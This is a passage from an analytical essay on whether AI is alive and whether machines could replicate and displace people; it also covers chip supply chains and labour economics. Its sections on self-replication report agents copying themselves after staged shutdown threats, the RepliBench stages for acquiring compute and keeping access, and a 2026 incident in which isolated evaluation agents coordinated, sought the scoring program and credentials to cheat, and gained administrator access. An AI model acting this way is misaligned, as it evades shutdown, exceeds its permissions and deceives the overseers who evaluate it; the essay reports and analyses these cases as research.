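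To test selection, Hintze designed a poor replicator and let 100 models compete for a fixed amount of computing. Only 5.5% of the original replicator's offspring were exact copies, but after 16 generations the figure was 92%, mainly because of two mutations. An earlier version of the experiment had chosen parents by speed alone. A mutant that barely trained its offspring won 99 of the 100 places, and the population died out in the next generation because none of those offspring could reproduce.

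Another line of models carried instructions for a simple game in which a player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. When Hintze selected for success in the game, a perfect player evolved in 107 steps. But traits deteriorated when he did not select for them. One genome contained 100 facts, and the first model could answer a question about each. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly.

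Training a new model in every generation takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also let programs copy a model's internal numbers directly, with small random changes. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. The surviving models improved at the game from 50% to only about 60% at best, and at the highest rate most populations died out. In twelve other populations, a mutation put a comment mark in the middle of the line of code that was meant to cause mutations. These populations then made perfect copies and stopped evolving.

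By an evolutionary definition, the populations had also stopped being alive, which is odd because they were copying themselves better than before. The mule presents the same problem. Both cases suggest that the ability to evolve is a better test of whether a population can adapt than of whether its members are alive.

These models were tiny, with at most about 1.2 million adjustable numbers. Hintze also tried Qwen3-0.6B, a real language model with 600 million. After about two days of training on a powerful rented chip, its offspring copied the genome almost exactly, but on tests of knowledge and reasoning it kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Qwen3-0.6B was also too small to write such a genome. The smallest model that managed it was 45 times as large, so for now the models that can design such a replicator cost too much to reproduce in this way.

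Hintze concludes that language models can meet NASA's definition of life if the word "chemical" is removed. The experiments show heredity, variation and selection in language models, but in every case the surrounding software ran the genome, supplied the computing power and prompted the offspring.

### The objection that programs do not make themselves

Jaeger argues that needing this kind of help distinguishes machines from living things. A cell's metabolism produces proteins, which have to fold into the right shapes before they work. They fold properly only in a carefully regulated chemical environment, which proteins in the cell's membrane maintain by controlling what enters and leaves. These processes depend on each other and together keep producing everything the cell needs to continue, so nobody outside the cell has to build or repair it.

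A program has no such loop. People supply its instructions, and the computer that runs it exists whether the program works or not. According to Jaeger, an algorithm's goals also come from outside, while an organism has its own goal of staying alive. He accepts that software can imitate self-production, which he says researchers have long known. But he thinks the imitation is extremely unlikely to be alive, partly because mathematical arguments suggest that no simulation can capture everything a living system might do. Those arguments would show that a simulated cell differs from a real one, but they would not rule out life in something unlike a cell.

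*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) draws a similar contrast between organisms and computers that lose their energy supply. An organism starts to decay, whereas a computer stops and can later resume where it left off. Some dried seeds, bacterial spores and the tiny animals called tardigrades are partial exceptions, because they can suspend their metabolism almost entirely and revive years later. But these organisms built the bodies that survive the pause, while a stored language model did not build the disk that holds it.

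A related objection is that a simulated metabolism does not metabolise anything, just as simulated rain does not make anyone wet. In Avida, "energy" is a share of processor time, and in the polynomial experiment it is a number in a formula. The computer uses real electricity, but the programs do not use it to build or repair the chip. This is a good objection to calling digital organisms alive on the grounds of metabolism or autopoiesis.

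Digital evolution is real evolution, whether or not the evolving programs count as alive. When a program in Tierra copies itself, the computer's memory then contains a second program, and a mutation in either copy passes to its descendants. A simulated flood is not a flood, but that objection does not apply here because a copy of a program is itself a program.

### The reply that all life depends on something

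Haseltine answers that every living thing depends on its surroundings. People need air, food and a suitable temperature, and viruses need cells, so machines can need data centres and still be alive. Hintze adds that people cannot make all the amino acids they need and cannot reproduce without a partner.

The reply shows that dependence alone does not disqualify machines. It is a weaker answer to Jaeger, who agrees that organisms need energy and materials from outside. His point is that organisms do the assembling themselves. A person needs food, but the person's body turns it into muscle without a technician's help. Viruses are a better comparison for machines, since a cell does nearly all the work of making new viruses. But a virus's genome directs that work, while a deployed model's file contains no instructions for making another computer or another copy of itself. Hintze's replicators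 are closer to viruses because their genomes direct the building of offspring. They could share the disputed status of viruses without being alive in the way a bacterium is.

One can also ask whether a system larger than the program is alive. In *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (2026), Korecki and Carissimo describe the data centre as the body of AI. It has a wall, takes in energy and water, and keeps its temperature between about 18 and 27°C. Its parts wear out and get replaced, much like cells. They admit that it cannot yet reproduce without people, and people do much of its maintenance too. A system that makes all the parts of a data centre would have to include the technicians, the chip factories and the mines. Such a system may well maintain itself, but it is most of the industrial economy, and people are among its parts.

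### Whether the material matters

Many supporters of artificial life argue that life depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Philosophers call this substrate neutrality. Moravec argued for it in *Mind Children* (1988) by imagining surgeons replacing each nerve cell in a brain with a device that does the same job. If no single replacement ends the person's mind, the finished machine should still have that mind. He extended the argument to every cell in the body, which would produce a robot that was presumably alive.

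In *The Cyborg Myth*, Jaeger compares this to replacing the planks of a wooden ship one at a time. A plank has a fixed shape and purpose, so a new one can do exactly what the old one did. But a nerve cell grows, responds to hormones, interacts with other kinds of cells and changes with its history. Nobody could list everything it does, so nobody could be sure that a replacement did it all. Sailors can also put their ship in dry dock for repairs, but a body has to keep running during every replacement.

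These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will carry out Moravec's procedure, but they do not show that life needs any particular material. Jaeger himself says that living and non-living matter differ in organisation rather than composition. Maturana and Varela described living cells as machines that create themselves, so their definition of autopoiesis does not exclude machines as such. A robot colony that made all its own parts, including its chips, and kept replacing them might meet it. Jaeger would still deny that a colony run by ordinary digital computers had goals of its own, because their software remains separate from the hardware, but the definition does not obviously include this further requirement.

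### Life, intelligence and consciousness

Bacteria are alive but do not think, and a chess computer plays brilliantly without being alive. Hintze cites, and agrees with this part of, an argument that intelligence evolved as one of the tools living things use to stay alive, so a language model's fluency is no evidence that it is alive. Not being alive is also no evidence that a machine lacks ability.

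Jaeger connects life and intelligence more closely. He thinks general intelligence includes the ability to set one's own goals, and that only self-making systems can have this ability. He therefore considers artificial general intelligence extremely unlikely within current AI research and calls superintelligence a myth. But he accepts that algorithms can outperform people at particular tasks. On his definition, a machine could take over every job in an office by doing it better than the staff and still lack general intelligence, so his argument gives little reason to think that machines won't displace people.

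Being conscious, or able to have experiences, is different from being alive. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* treats metabolism as the outward sign of a conscious subject, but this depends on idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental. Without that premise, metabolism is weak evidence of experience, since yeast also metabolises and probably isn't conscious.

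Hintze suggests that evidence of life in machines would raise the question of their moral status. It might, but it would do little to answer that question. Disinfecting a kitchen kills enormous numbers of living bacteria, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs them.

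## Whether machines can reproduce and sustain themselves without people

To outlast people, machines would have to make more machines and keep them running, but they would not have to be alive. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, von Neumann, whose idea Hintze borrowed, worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. Nobody has yet built a machine that does this from raw materials. AI agents can already copy their own software in tests, so the largest remaining gap is in manufacturing and repairing hardware without people.

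### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

It seems natural to think that a machine must be more complicated than whatever it makes, as a lathe is more complicated than the bolts it cuts. If this were always true, each generation of machines would be simpler than the last, and reproduction would soon stop. Von Neumann avoided the problem with a design in four parts:

- a constructor, which builds whatever a description tells it to, using parts from a store;
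- a copier, which duplicates a description without acting on it;
- a controller, which runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the new description into the new machine;
- a description of the constructor, copier and controller, stored on a tape.

If A, B and C stand for the constructor, copier and controller, and φ(X) for the description of X, then the machine produces its own duplicate:

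A + B + C + φ(A + B + C) → A + B + C + φ(A + B + C)

The machine uses the description in two ways: it follows it as instructions and it copies it. Without the copier, the tape would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on forever. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, following it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann worked out this design before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953.

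The design also allows complexity to grow. Suppose that someone adds the plans for a drill, D, to the tape. The constructor can build anything that the tape describes, so the offspring has a drill that its parent lacked:

A + B + C + φ(A + B + C + D) → A + B + C + D + φ(A + B + C + D)

The copier duplicates the longer tape, so every later generation has a drill too. If the copier makes an error in the plans for the drill, the descendants inherit a different drill but can usually still reproduce. An error in the plans for the copier would usually leave them unable to reproduce. Damage to the drill itself is not passed on to the next generation.

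This shows that it is logically possible for machines to reproduce and evolve. But von Neumann's machine takes finished parts from a store, and he did not explain how machines could restock it. He then moved to an even more abstract version on a grid of cells, which needs no supply of parts.

### Copying, paying and manufacturing

"Self-replicating AI" can mean a program that copies its files to another computer, a program that obtains the money and computers to keep its copies running, or machines that manufacture the computers. Software is easy to copy, but a copy does nothing until a computer runs it, and somebody usually has to pay for the computer.

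Suppose renting a computer costs $50 a day for each copy of a program. If each copy earns $60 a day, the number of copies can grow by up to 20% a day. If each earns $40, they will all shut down once their savings run out, however well the program copies itself. As the copies multiplied, they would also compete with each other for work, which would lower their earnings. The program could steal computing time instead, but the computers' owners would then have a reason to find and delete it, as they do with malware.

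### Tests of self-copying

The best-known test of copying comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) built 32 agents by combining different language models with the same supporting software. They gave each agent the login details for a second virtual machine and told it to replicate itself there, without explaining how. The agent had to transfer its files, work out which software was missing, install it and start the copy. A trial counted as a success only if the copy was running independently and answered a message.

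Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once in ten trials. Two succeeded seven times, and one whose model was small enough for a mid-range personal computer succeeded three times. Agents with more capable models generally did better, with a correlation of 0.69 between general ability and success. Ten trials give only a rough measure, since seven successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 90%. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten trials about 6% of the time, so some of the 21 agents that never succeeded may also be capable of it.

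Pan and colleagues mainly used open-weight models, because an agent can copy a model only if it has the model's files. Most agents based on commercial models reach the model over the internet. If such an agent copied its own software, both the original and the copy would stop working when the company switched the model off.

The researchers also report cases in which an agent copied itself without being told to. They staged a scenario in which an agent doing an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut it down. These cases show that uninstructed copying can happen, but a staged threat is poor evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. Müller and colleagues cite the study as showing self-replication "without explicit prompting", which fits this scenario but not the main result.

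The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has a broader set of tests called RepliBench. It covers obtaining a model's files and computers to run it on, installing the model, and keeping access to those computers. The tasks include buying computing time and passing the identity checks that financial services require. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks results on 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time.

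The models were best at obtaining money and computers and worst at installing themselves and keeping access. The Fudan agents did manage the installation, but they received a machine that was ready to use, and their copies only had to answer a greeting, not stay running for weeks while someone tried to remove them.

A real attempt would also require an agent to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13% of the time. Real stages are not equally hard, and an agent might retry, but poor performance at one stage can still ruin the attempt. The UK AI Security Institute considered success in the real world unlikely at the time and had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Its report covers models released up to October 2025, but systems from 2026 can handle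 much longer tasks.

Some of the obstacles may already be weaker. Müller and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Air and colleagues, *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*, in which models exploited security weaknesses to copy themselves without authorisation. An agent that can do this does not need anyone to give it login details. But Müller and colleagues say such copying is not yet a result of evolution.

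### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence of how AI agents act outside replication tests. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 of them then joined the attack.

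OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The agents divided the work among themselves over several days, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Some left notes for others when their time was running out. Nobody had told them to collaborate in this case, but the cooperation may have come partly from training. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

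Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were seeking access to the scoring program or information about it, 89 were seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 were seeking shared equipment or login details, and 21 were trying to help the group. The listed motives do not include survival or reproduction, though METR did not check the classifications in detail.

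Some agents even volunteered for experiments that might crash them or make their tasks impossible to finish, because the results would help others cheat. This is hard to explain if they had a strong drive for self-preservation. But agents might still try to stay active if that helped them reach a goal. They didn't need to value computer access for its own sake to seek it, and the same could be true of survival.

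The agents also did not reproduce during the period METR studied, and OpenAI had launched them. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and the attack faded. They had acted without permission for days but depended completely on computers that other people owned and could turn off.

METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July. OpenAI reported that agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster over the following six days. Dwarkesh Patel observed, according to Platformer, that public evidence does not rule out agents having set up lasting copies inside OpenAI, or having copied their own model files out of the company, after 12 July. Nobody has publicly shown that either happened.

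### What one AI chip needs

An agent that could copy itself freely and pay its bills would still run on computers made by people. An AI chip starts as quartz, which furnace operators heat with carbon to make silicon. Chemical plants purify the silicon until fewer than one atom in a billion is foreign. Other plants melt it, draw it into a single large crystal and cut the crystal into wafers. Mines and refineries must also supply copper, tungsten and many other materials.

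A chip factory then builds the circuits on the wafer in layers, through hundreds of steps that take several months. The most demanding step is lithography, in which a machine uses light to project the pattern for a layer onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Inside each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce the light, and mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct it onto the wafer. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, many from specialised suppliers.

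Other factories make memory chips and join them to the processor. Workers install the finished package in a server, which also needs circuit boards, power supplies, cooling and network cables. A leading AI chip uses about a kilowatt, so running one continuously for a year takes roughly 8,800 kilowatt-hours, about as much electricity as three typical British homes use. The supply depends on power stations, transformers, power lines and the crews who repair them after storms.

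Nearly every machine in this chain contains chips. A popular Techno-Science essay on whether AI could survive without people calls this a circular dependency, because the robots that repaired the factories would need parts from the same factories. Such a circle can keep going, as it has for billions of years in cells, which need proteins to make proteins. The difficulty is completing the circle without people and restarting it if it stops.

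### Which steps robots already perform

Robots already do much of the repetitive work in the chain, especially in places engineers have designed around them, but people still do most of the work that changes from day to day.

| Stage | What automated machines do | What people mostly do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Driverless trucks and trains carry ore at some large mines | Repair vehicles, plan new workings |
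| Chip factories | Carriers move wafers between machines, and robot arms load them | Install, adjust and repair the machines |
| Lithography machines | Computer-controlled tools shape and measure parts | Assemble the machines and install them |
| Servers | Machines place components on circuit boards | Fit cables, complete the assembly |
| Electricity | Control systems balance supply and demand | Build and repair plants and lines |
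| Data centres | Software shifts work away from failed computers | Replace failed parts |

The Japanese company Fanuc comes closest to Butler's picture of machines making machines. Its robots have assembled other robots for up to a month at a time without supervision. But its factory still needs parts and materials from outside, and people repair it. Motor manufacturers, foundries and chip factories would all have to run without people before Fanuc's robots could reproduce by themselves.

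Repair is harder to automate than assembly because repair jobs are seldom identical. A robot on a production line may handle thousands of identical parts, each already in the right position. A technician may have to reach a leaking pipe behind a cabinet, discover that an earlier repair used the wrong fitting, and improvise a replacement. AI systems can already help people diagnose faults, and companies have begun trying humanoid robots on simple factory jobs, but neither can yet do the wide range of work that maintenance crews do.

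This unevenness matters because machines that can do almost every job still depend on people for the rest. If robots did 99 of the 100 jobs needed to keep a chip factory open, people would still decide whether it stayed open. An AI system could hire or persuade people to do the remaining job, which would be a form of power over them, but it would still need them.

### How far the loop is from closing

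In a 2004 review of designs for self-replicating machines, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle separated three requirements for a system that can reproduce. It must make all its own parts (matter closure), supply all its own energy (energy closure) and control all its own work (control closure). A workshop of about a dozen different machine tools can make nearly all the parts for another such workshop, but people have to supply the metal, direct the cutting and assemble the parts.

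NASA explored the idea on a larger scale in a 1980 summer study of a factory on the Moon. Mobile machines would gather lunar soil, and the factory would extract metals from it, cast parts, make solar cells and assemble more factories. The designers proposed a machine for making computer chips, but thought it might be more practical to send chips from Earth, as "vitamins" that the factory could not produce for itself.

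Even a small need for "vitamins", the parts a self-replicating factory must import, becomes large as the factories multiply. Suppose a 100-tonne factory builds one copy of itself a year, making 99 tonnes of the copy and importing one tonne of chips, and every copy does the same. The factories need one tonne of chips in the first year and 512 tonnes in the tenth, when they build 512 new factories, although each is still 99% self-sufficient. They cannot multiply faster than their supply of chips grows, so whoever makes the chips can stop the growth by withholding them.

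Progress in AI has helped most with control. Software can now plan long tasks and write programs for other machines, which was the hardest requirement on Freitas and Merkle's list. AI has done much less to simplify chipmaking. Energy falls between the two, because sunlight is available almost everywhere, but solar panels wear out and most of them need purified silicon.

A machine economy might manage with cruder chips. The first commercial microprocessor, which Intel introduced in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, while Nvidia's B200, an AI chip, has 208 billion. Machines could make chips like Intel's with much simpler equipment and use them to control pumps and motors, but those chips could not run a large language model. Machines that relied on them might reproduce without being intelligent enough to compete with people.

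Machines could also store spare chips. If 5% of the chips in a data centre failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after 13 years. Power would be a problem much sooner. If everyone disappeared tonight, fuel deliveries would stop, faults would go unrepaired, and most electricity grids would probably fail within days or weeks. Butler's 1863 judgement that machines would be in serious trouble without people therefore still holds.

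It is harder to say how long this will remain true. In 2012 NASA researchers, including Philip Metzger, modelled an industry in space that would start with equipment from Earth and become self-sufficient in 20 to 40 years. The estimate was for a deliberate programme, and nobody has started one on that scale. On Earth, machines could start with the mines, factories and power stations that people have already built. Robots that could do general repair work might take over these sites one job at a time, and firms would have a reason to buy them long before anyone intended to remove people from the whole chain of production.

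How long a site can run without anyone entering it is a better measure of independence than how many robots it has. A robot factory that runs for a month without people is impressive, but a self-sustaining chip industry would have to run for decades and replace its own machinery. Even if software becomes much more capable within a few years, building and testing the physical equipment would take time. AI could speed up that work, but building a new mine or chip factory would still take far longer than copying a program.

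### How organisms depend on their surroundings

Haseltine and Hintze are right that organisms also depend on things they do not make, but nature provides those things ready to use. A cyanobacterium, a photosynthetic microbe, can make another cyanobacterium from light, water, air and a few dissolved minerals, often within a day. By contrast, the smallest known industrial system that can make an advanced chip from rock and sunlight includes factories on several continents.

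People are less self-sufficient than cyanobacteria because they have to eat other organisms. But wild plants grow without human help and cannot refuse to be eaten, whereas machines get chips and repairs from people, who could refuse to supply them. The fairest comparison is between the whole industrial economy and the whole living world. Both contain many specialised parts that depend on one another, but life sustained itself for billions of years before people existed, while industry has always needed people to run it.

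A Techno-Science essay compares AI to an astronaut, who survives in space only with equipment from Earth. It argues that even a machine civilisation with its own factories would be vulnerable to a solar storm like the one in September 1859, which disrupted telegraph networks. People could grow food and rebuild after such a storm, so machines might have a reason to keep them as insurance.

The essay cites a 2017 estimate that a comparable storm has a 3% to 10.3% chance of occurring in any decade, and concludes that a global blackout is almost certain over several centuries. Only the higher figure supports that conclusion, because the chance of at least one such storm in 300 years is about 96% at 10.3% a decade, but 60% at 3%. A storm of that size also need not black out the whole world. It would mainly endanger long power lines and the transformers connected to them, so machines could keep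 spare transformers and disconnected repair robots in storage.

The case for keeping people as insurance is stronger for unexpected failures that affect all machines of one kind, such as a design fault, because people would not share the fault. But protection against such failures would require only enough people to restart the factories, and it would give the machines no reason to leave those people in charge.

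## Whether people would be displaced, and whether they could prevent it

To "supplant" people can mean that they lose their work, lose control, decline in numbers or die out. Some of these can happen without the others. Retired people do no paid work but still vote, and a colonised people can lose control of its country while its population grows. Machines could take over most paid work, or most of the decisions that shape the future, while still depending on people for chips and repairs.

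As engines took over the work of horses and mules in the United States, the number of these animals fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Owners stopped breeding animals they had no use for, although enough people liked riding to keep horses from dying out. Nobody breeds people for work, so unemployment would not shrink the human population in the same way.

The human population could instead shrink through low birth rates. A population stays steady if women have about 2.1 children each on average. At 1.4, close to the present rate in the European Union, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before. If that rate continued for ten generations, or roughly 300 years, the population would fall to less than 2% of its original size. AI companions might lower birth rates further if many people preferred them to human partners. This is speculative, and 300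 years is plenty of time for birth rates to recover.

Extinction would require something to kill people everywhere or to deprive them of food, land or energy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes an estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, which is a personal judgement rather than a calculation. He sees a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result, through pollution, exhausted resources or war. If that happens, he thinks the last survivors will most likely die between 2040 and 2050. Those dates look much too early, because his scenario requires automated industries that can sustain an economy without people, and mines and chip factories are still far from that.

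### How institutions could stop serving people

People could lose their work and their control to machines that are neither alive nor hostile. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen through ordinary decisions by firms, officials and customers who each find a machine cheaper or better than a person.

Their argument starts from why institutions serve people at all. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter even more. It is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

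In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Firms therefore make coffee, houses and films largely because workers have money and want these things. If machines did the work, the money would go to whoever owned or controlled the machines, and production would follow their wishes.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and police sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Automated police would refuse only if someone had designed them to. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments that could replace these people with machines to states funded by oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army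 and the elite.

They make a similar argument about culture. An ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems could keep spreading the ideology, it could do much more damage before it died out.

People might be displaced and still prosper. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the share paid to workers falls from 60% to 1%. Workers would together earn two-thirds more than before, but 99% of all income would go elsewhere, along with most of the influence that money brings. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford necessities because machines had outbid them for land and energy.

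People can also lose control of decisions they still formally make. If an AI system prepares 1,000 benefit decisions a day and one official has eight hours to check them, the official has about 29 seconds for each. The system then in effect makes most of the decisions, even though the official signs them all.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. Norway was a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, so established institutions can survive a windfall that makes citizens' taxes less important. But Norway still needed its people to run the hospitals, the army and the oil rigs, whereas Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state that needs its people for almost nothing. Being needed has not always protected people. Slave owners depended on the labour of the people they enslaved, who could not refuse to work. Workers gained influence when they were needed and free to withhold their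 labour. If machines could replace them, threatening to stop work would no longer give them influence.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios in which people are displaced assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment or political unrest might interrupt that progress. A government facing millions of angry voters could restrict AI while those voters still had influence, so the outcome depends largely on whether people notice their loss of influence in time.

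### What a one-dollar machine does to wages

Economists have a long-standing reason to doubt that machines could leave people with nothing to do. Suppose that in one hour a machine can write 60 reports or cook 6 meals, while a person can write 1 report or cook 3 meals. The machine is faster at both tasks, but in the time it takes to cook a meal it could write 10 reports, whereas the person could write only a third of a report in the time they take to cook one.

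If two reports trade for one meal, the person can cook for an hour and trade the meals for 6 reports, instead of writing 1. The machine's owner can have it write for an hour and trade the reports for 30 meals, instead of having it cook 6. Both sides gain because the person has a comparative advantage in cooking, meaning that the person gives up fewer reports than the machine does to produce a meal.

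Comparative advantage makes trade worthwhile, but it does not guarantee good pay. Suppose anyone can rent as many machines as they want for one dollar an hour. Employers then have no reason to pay a person more than a dollar for work that a machine does in an hour. In the example, the machine cooks 6 meals an hour, so a person who cooks 3 can earn at most 50 cents an hour. Cooking is still the person's best choice, since writing reports would pay less than 2 cents an hour.

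Whether anyone can live on 50 cents an hour depends on prices. Suppose the cook used to earn $30 an hour, so the labour in each meal cost $10 and now costs about 17 cents. Leaving ingredients aside, an hour's pay still buys 3 meals, and it buys 30 reports instead of 1. But if a flat still costs $30 a day, a day's rent used to take one hour of work and now takes 60. Falling wages hurt people most when they have to buy things that machines cannot make more of, above all land.

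Automation might also change rents. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) presents a model in which automation raises the income from scarce things such as land only if it lowers total real spending on automated goods. Cheap machines therefore do not necessarily make housing more expensive. Housing would probably become more expensive if machine owners wanted the same land for data centres and power stations.

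Other economic models support the wage ceiling. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the wage of workers whom AI can replace equals the price of AI while firms are switching to it. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds that even AI no better than an average person can lower wages without reducing employment. A country could therefore have full employment and still have workers in serious financial trouble.

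The economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he supposes that computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages then approach the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero because computing keeps expanding. He still expects average wages to end up higher than before (Fortune, 2026), provided that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. That condition leaves out land, which caused the trouble in the example.

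The ceiling applies only once there are enough machines that can do the job. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that some physical work may need so much computing that people keep doing it for a long time, which would keep labour's share of income above zero. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that pay will rise for work whose results are hard to measure, because such work is hard to automate. It adds that better measurement could quickly end this advantage.

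### Ownership, redistribution and the demand for people

People who own the machines need not become poor if wages fall. But a household that lives on $60,000 a year from work would need $1.2 million invested at a 5% return to replace that income, and few households have that much. Higher returns would lower the amount needed, but people with no savings would still have no investment income.

Ownership may not preserve power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, so the example is better evidence that owners can lose power than that they will become poor.

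Governments could redistribute the gains. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists proposals from Anthropic, including investment accounts, insurance against lost wages and a larger safety net. Kulveit and colleagues object that this only moves the problem, because living on state payments gives people less power over the state and leaves them more subject to its power.

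Pensioners are a useful test of this objection. In many countries they depend heavily on state payments, but politicians are reluctant to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Redistribution can therefore last while elections decide who governs, but it would be much less secure if rulers no longer needed to win them.

Customers may also want a person for some jobs even when a machine performs better. People still pay to watch human chess champions, although computers play better, and many would probably prefer a human nurse, priest or waiter. Pay for such work can stay above the price of a machine because customers do not regard the machine's service as the same thing. One host of the economics podcast empiricrafting, discussing Restrepo's paper, expects this kind of work, together with work that is physically hard to automate, to keep labour's share above zero for centuries.

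But the customers need incomes. If one person in a hundred owned nearly all the machines, the other 99 would compete to serve that person. They could be comfortable, but they would have little say in how the world was run, much like the pampered animals in Butler's letter.

### Employment since 2022

People have adopted AI quickly. By the middle of 2025, 46% of adults in one American survey used language models at work, according to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The same paper contains the best-known evidence that AI is displacing workers. It uses payroll records to track employment in occupations whose tasks AI can do, such as programming and customer service. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable.

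Vibration's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 19% from the Stanford research. The gap comes mainly from slower hiring rather than layoffs, and the researchers caution that it is a correlation.

Germany shows a similar pattern. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that the number of 20- to 24-year-olds working full time in highly exposed occupations has fallen from about 279,000 to 239,000 since 2022. But total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 1.8%, while it fell by 6.4% in the least exposed. If AI were already displacing workers of all ages, employment would be more likely to fall in the most exposed occupations and grow in the least exposed.

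In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but fewer people are leaving permanent jobs. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, find no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Employers may be keeping their staff and hiring fewer beginners, in which case the change would be slow to show up in total employment.

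Several studies find no such effect on the young:

- In the European Union, the rate at which employers took on young workers fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025. For people aged 30 to 49 it fell from 10.2% to 8.9%, a slightly larger drop in proportion. Infobae attributes these figures to Eurofound, an EU agency.
- In the United States, unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates, according to Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*.
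- In Canada, the hiring rate for young people fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs more vulnerable to replacement. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* adds that firms may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic.

Employers' accounts also suggest that AI has had a small effect on jobs so far. Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru* describes an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Of those that used AI, 11% had cut staff in the past year and 39% had added staff. Only 9% of the employers that cut staff called AI the main reason, which is about 1% of all the employers using it. However, employers may not know the true cause of their cuts, or may prefer not to give it.

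AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start careers, but it has not noticeably reduced total employment. The forecasts of displacement could still be right, because they concern machines that can do nearly every job. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the early tasks and collapse only as automation nears completion. If the model is right, good employment figures are little reassurance, but they are also hardly evidence against the forecasts. Falling pay for experienced workers in highly automated occupations would be clearer evidence in their favor.

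### Why stopping is difficult

The case for inevitability rests mainly on competition. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of AI companies write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This supports Sutton's premise that humanity has no single will. Even if every developer would prefer a slower pace, each may race because it expects the others to.

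Two companies with the following invented payoffs are in this position. The numbers show what one company gains from each combination of choices.

| Its choice | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each company gains one more by racing than by slowing down, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

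A penalty can change the outcome. With a fine of 2 for racing, a company that races alone gains 2 instead of 4, and slowing down is the better choice whatever the other company does. If inspectors catch only half the violations, the fine must be twice as large to have the same average effect. A penalty works even if the companies do not trust each other, as long as someone can detect and punish violations.

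The danger of AI may also change the payoffs. Suppose a company that raced alone would gain only 2 because it would suffer from any disaster it caused. It would then prefer to slow down if it expected its rival to do the same, but it would still race if it expected its rival to race. Reliable information about what rivals are doing might then be enough for both to slow down. The argument that competition makes AI unstoppable is therefore strongest if companies expect to keep the gains from winning while other people bear most of the harm.

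### Technologies that people have restrained

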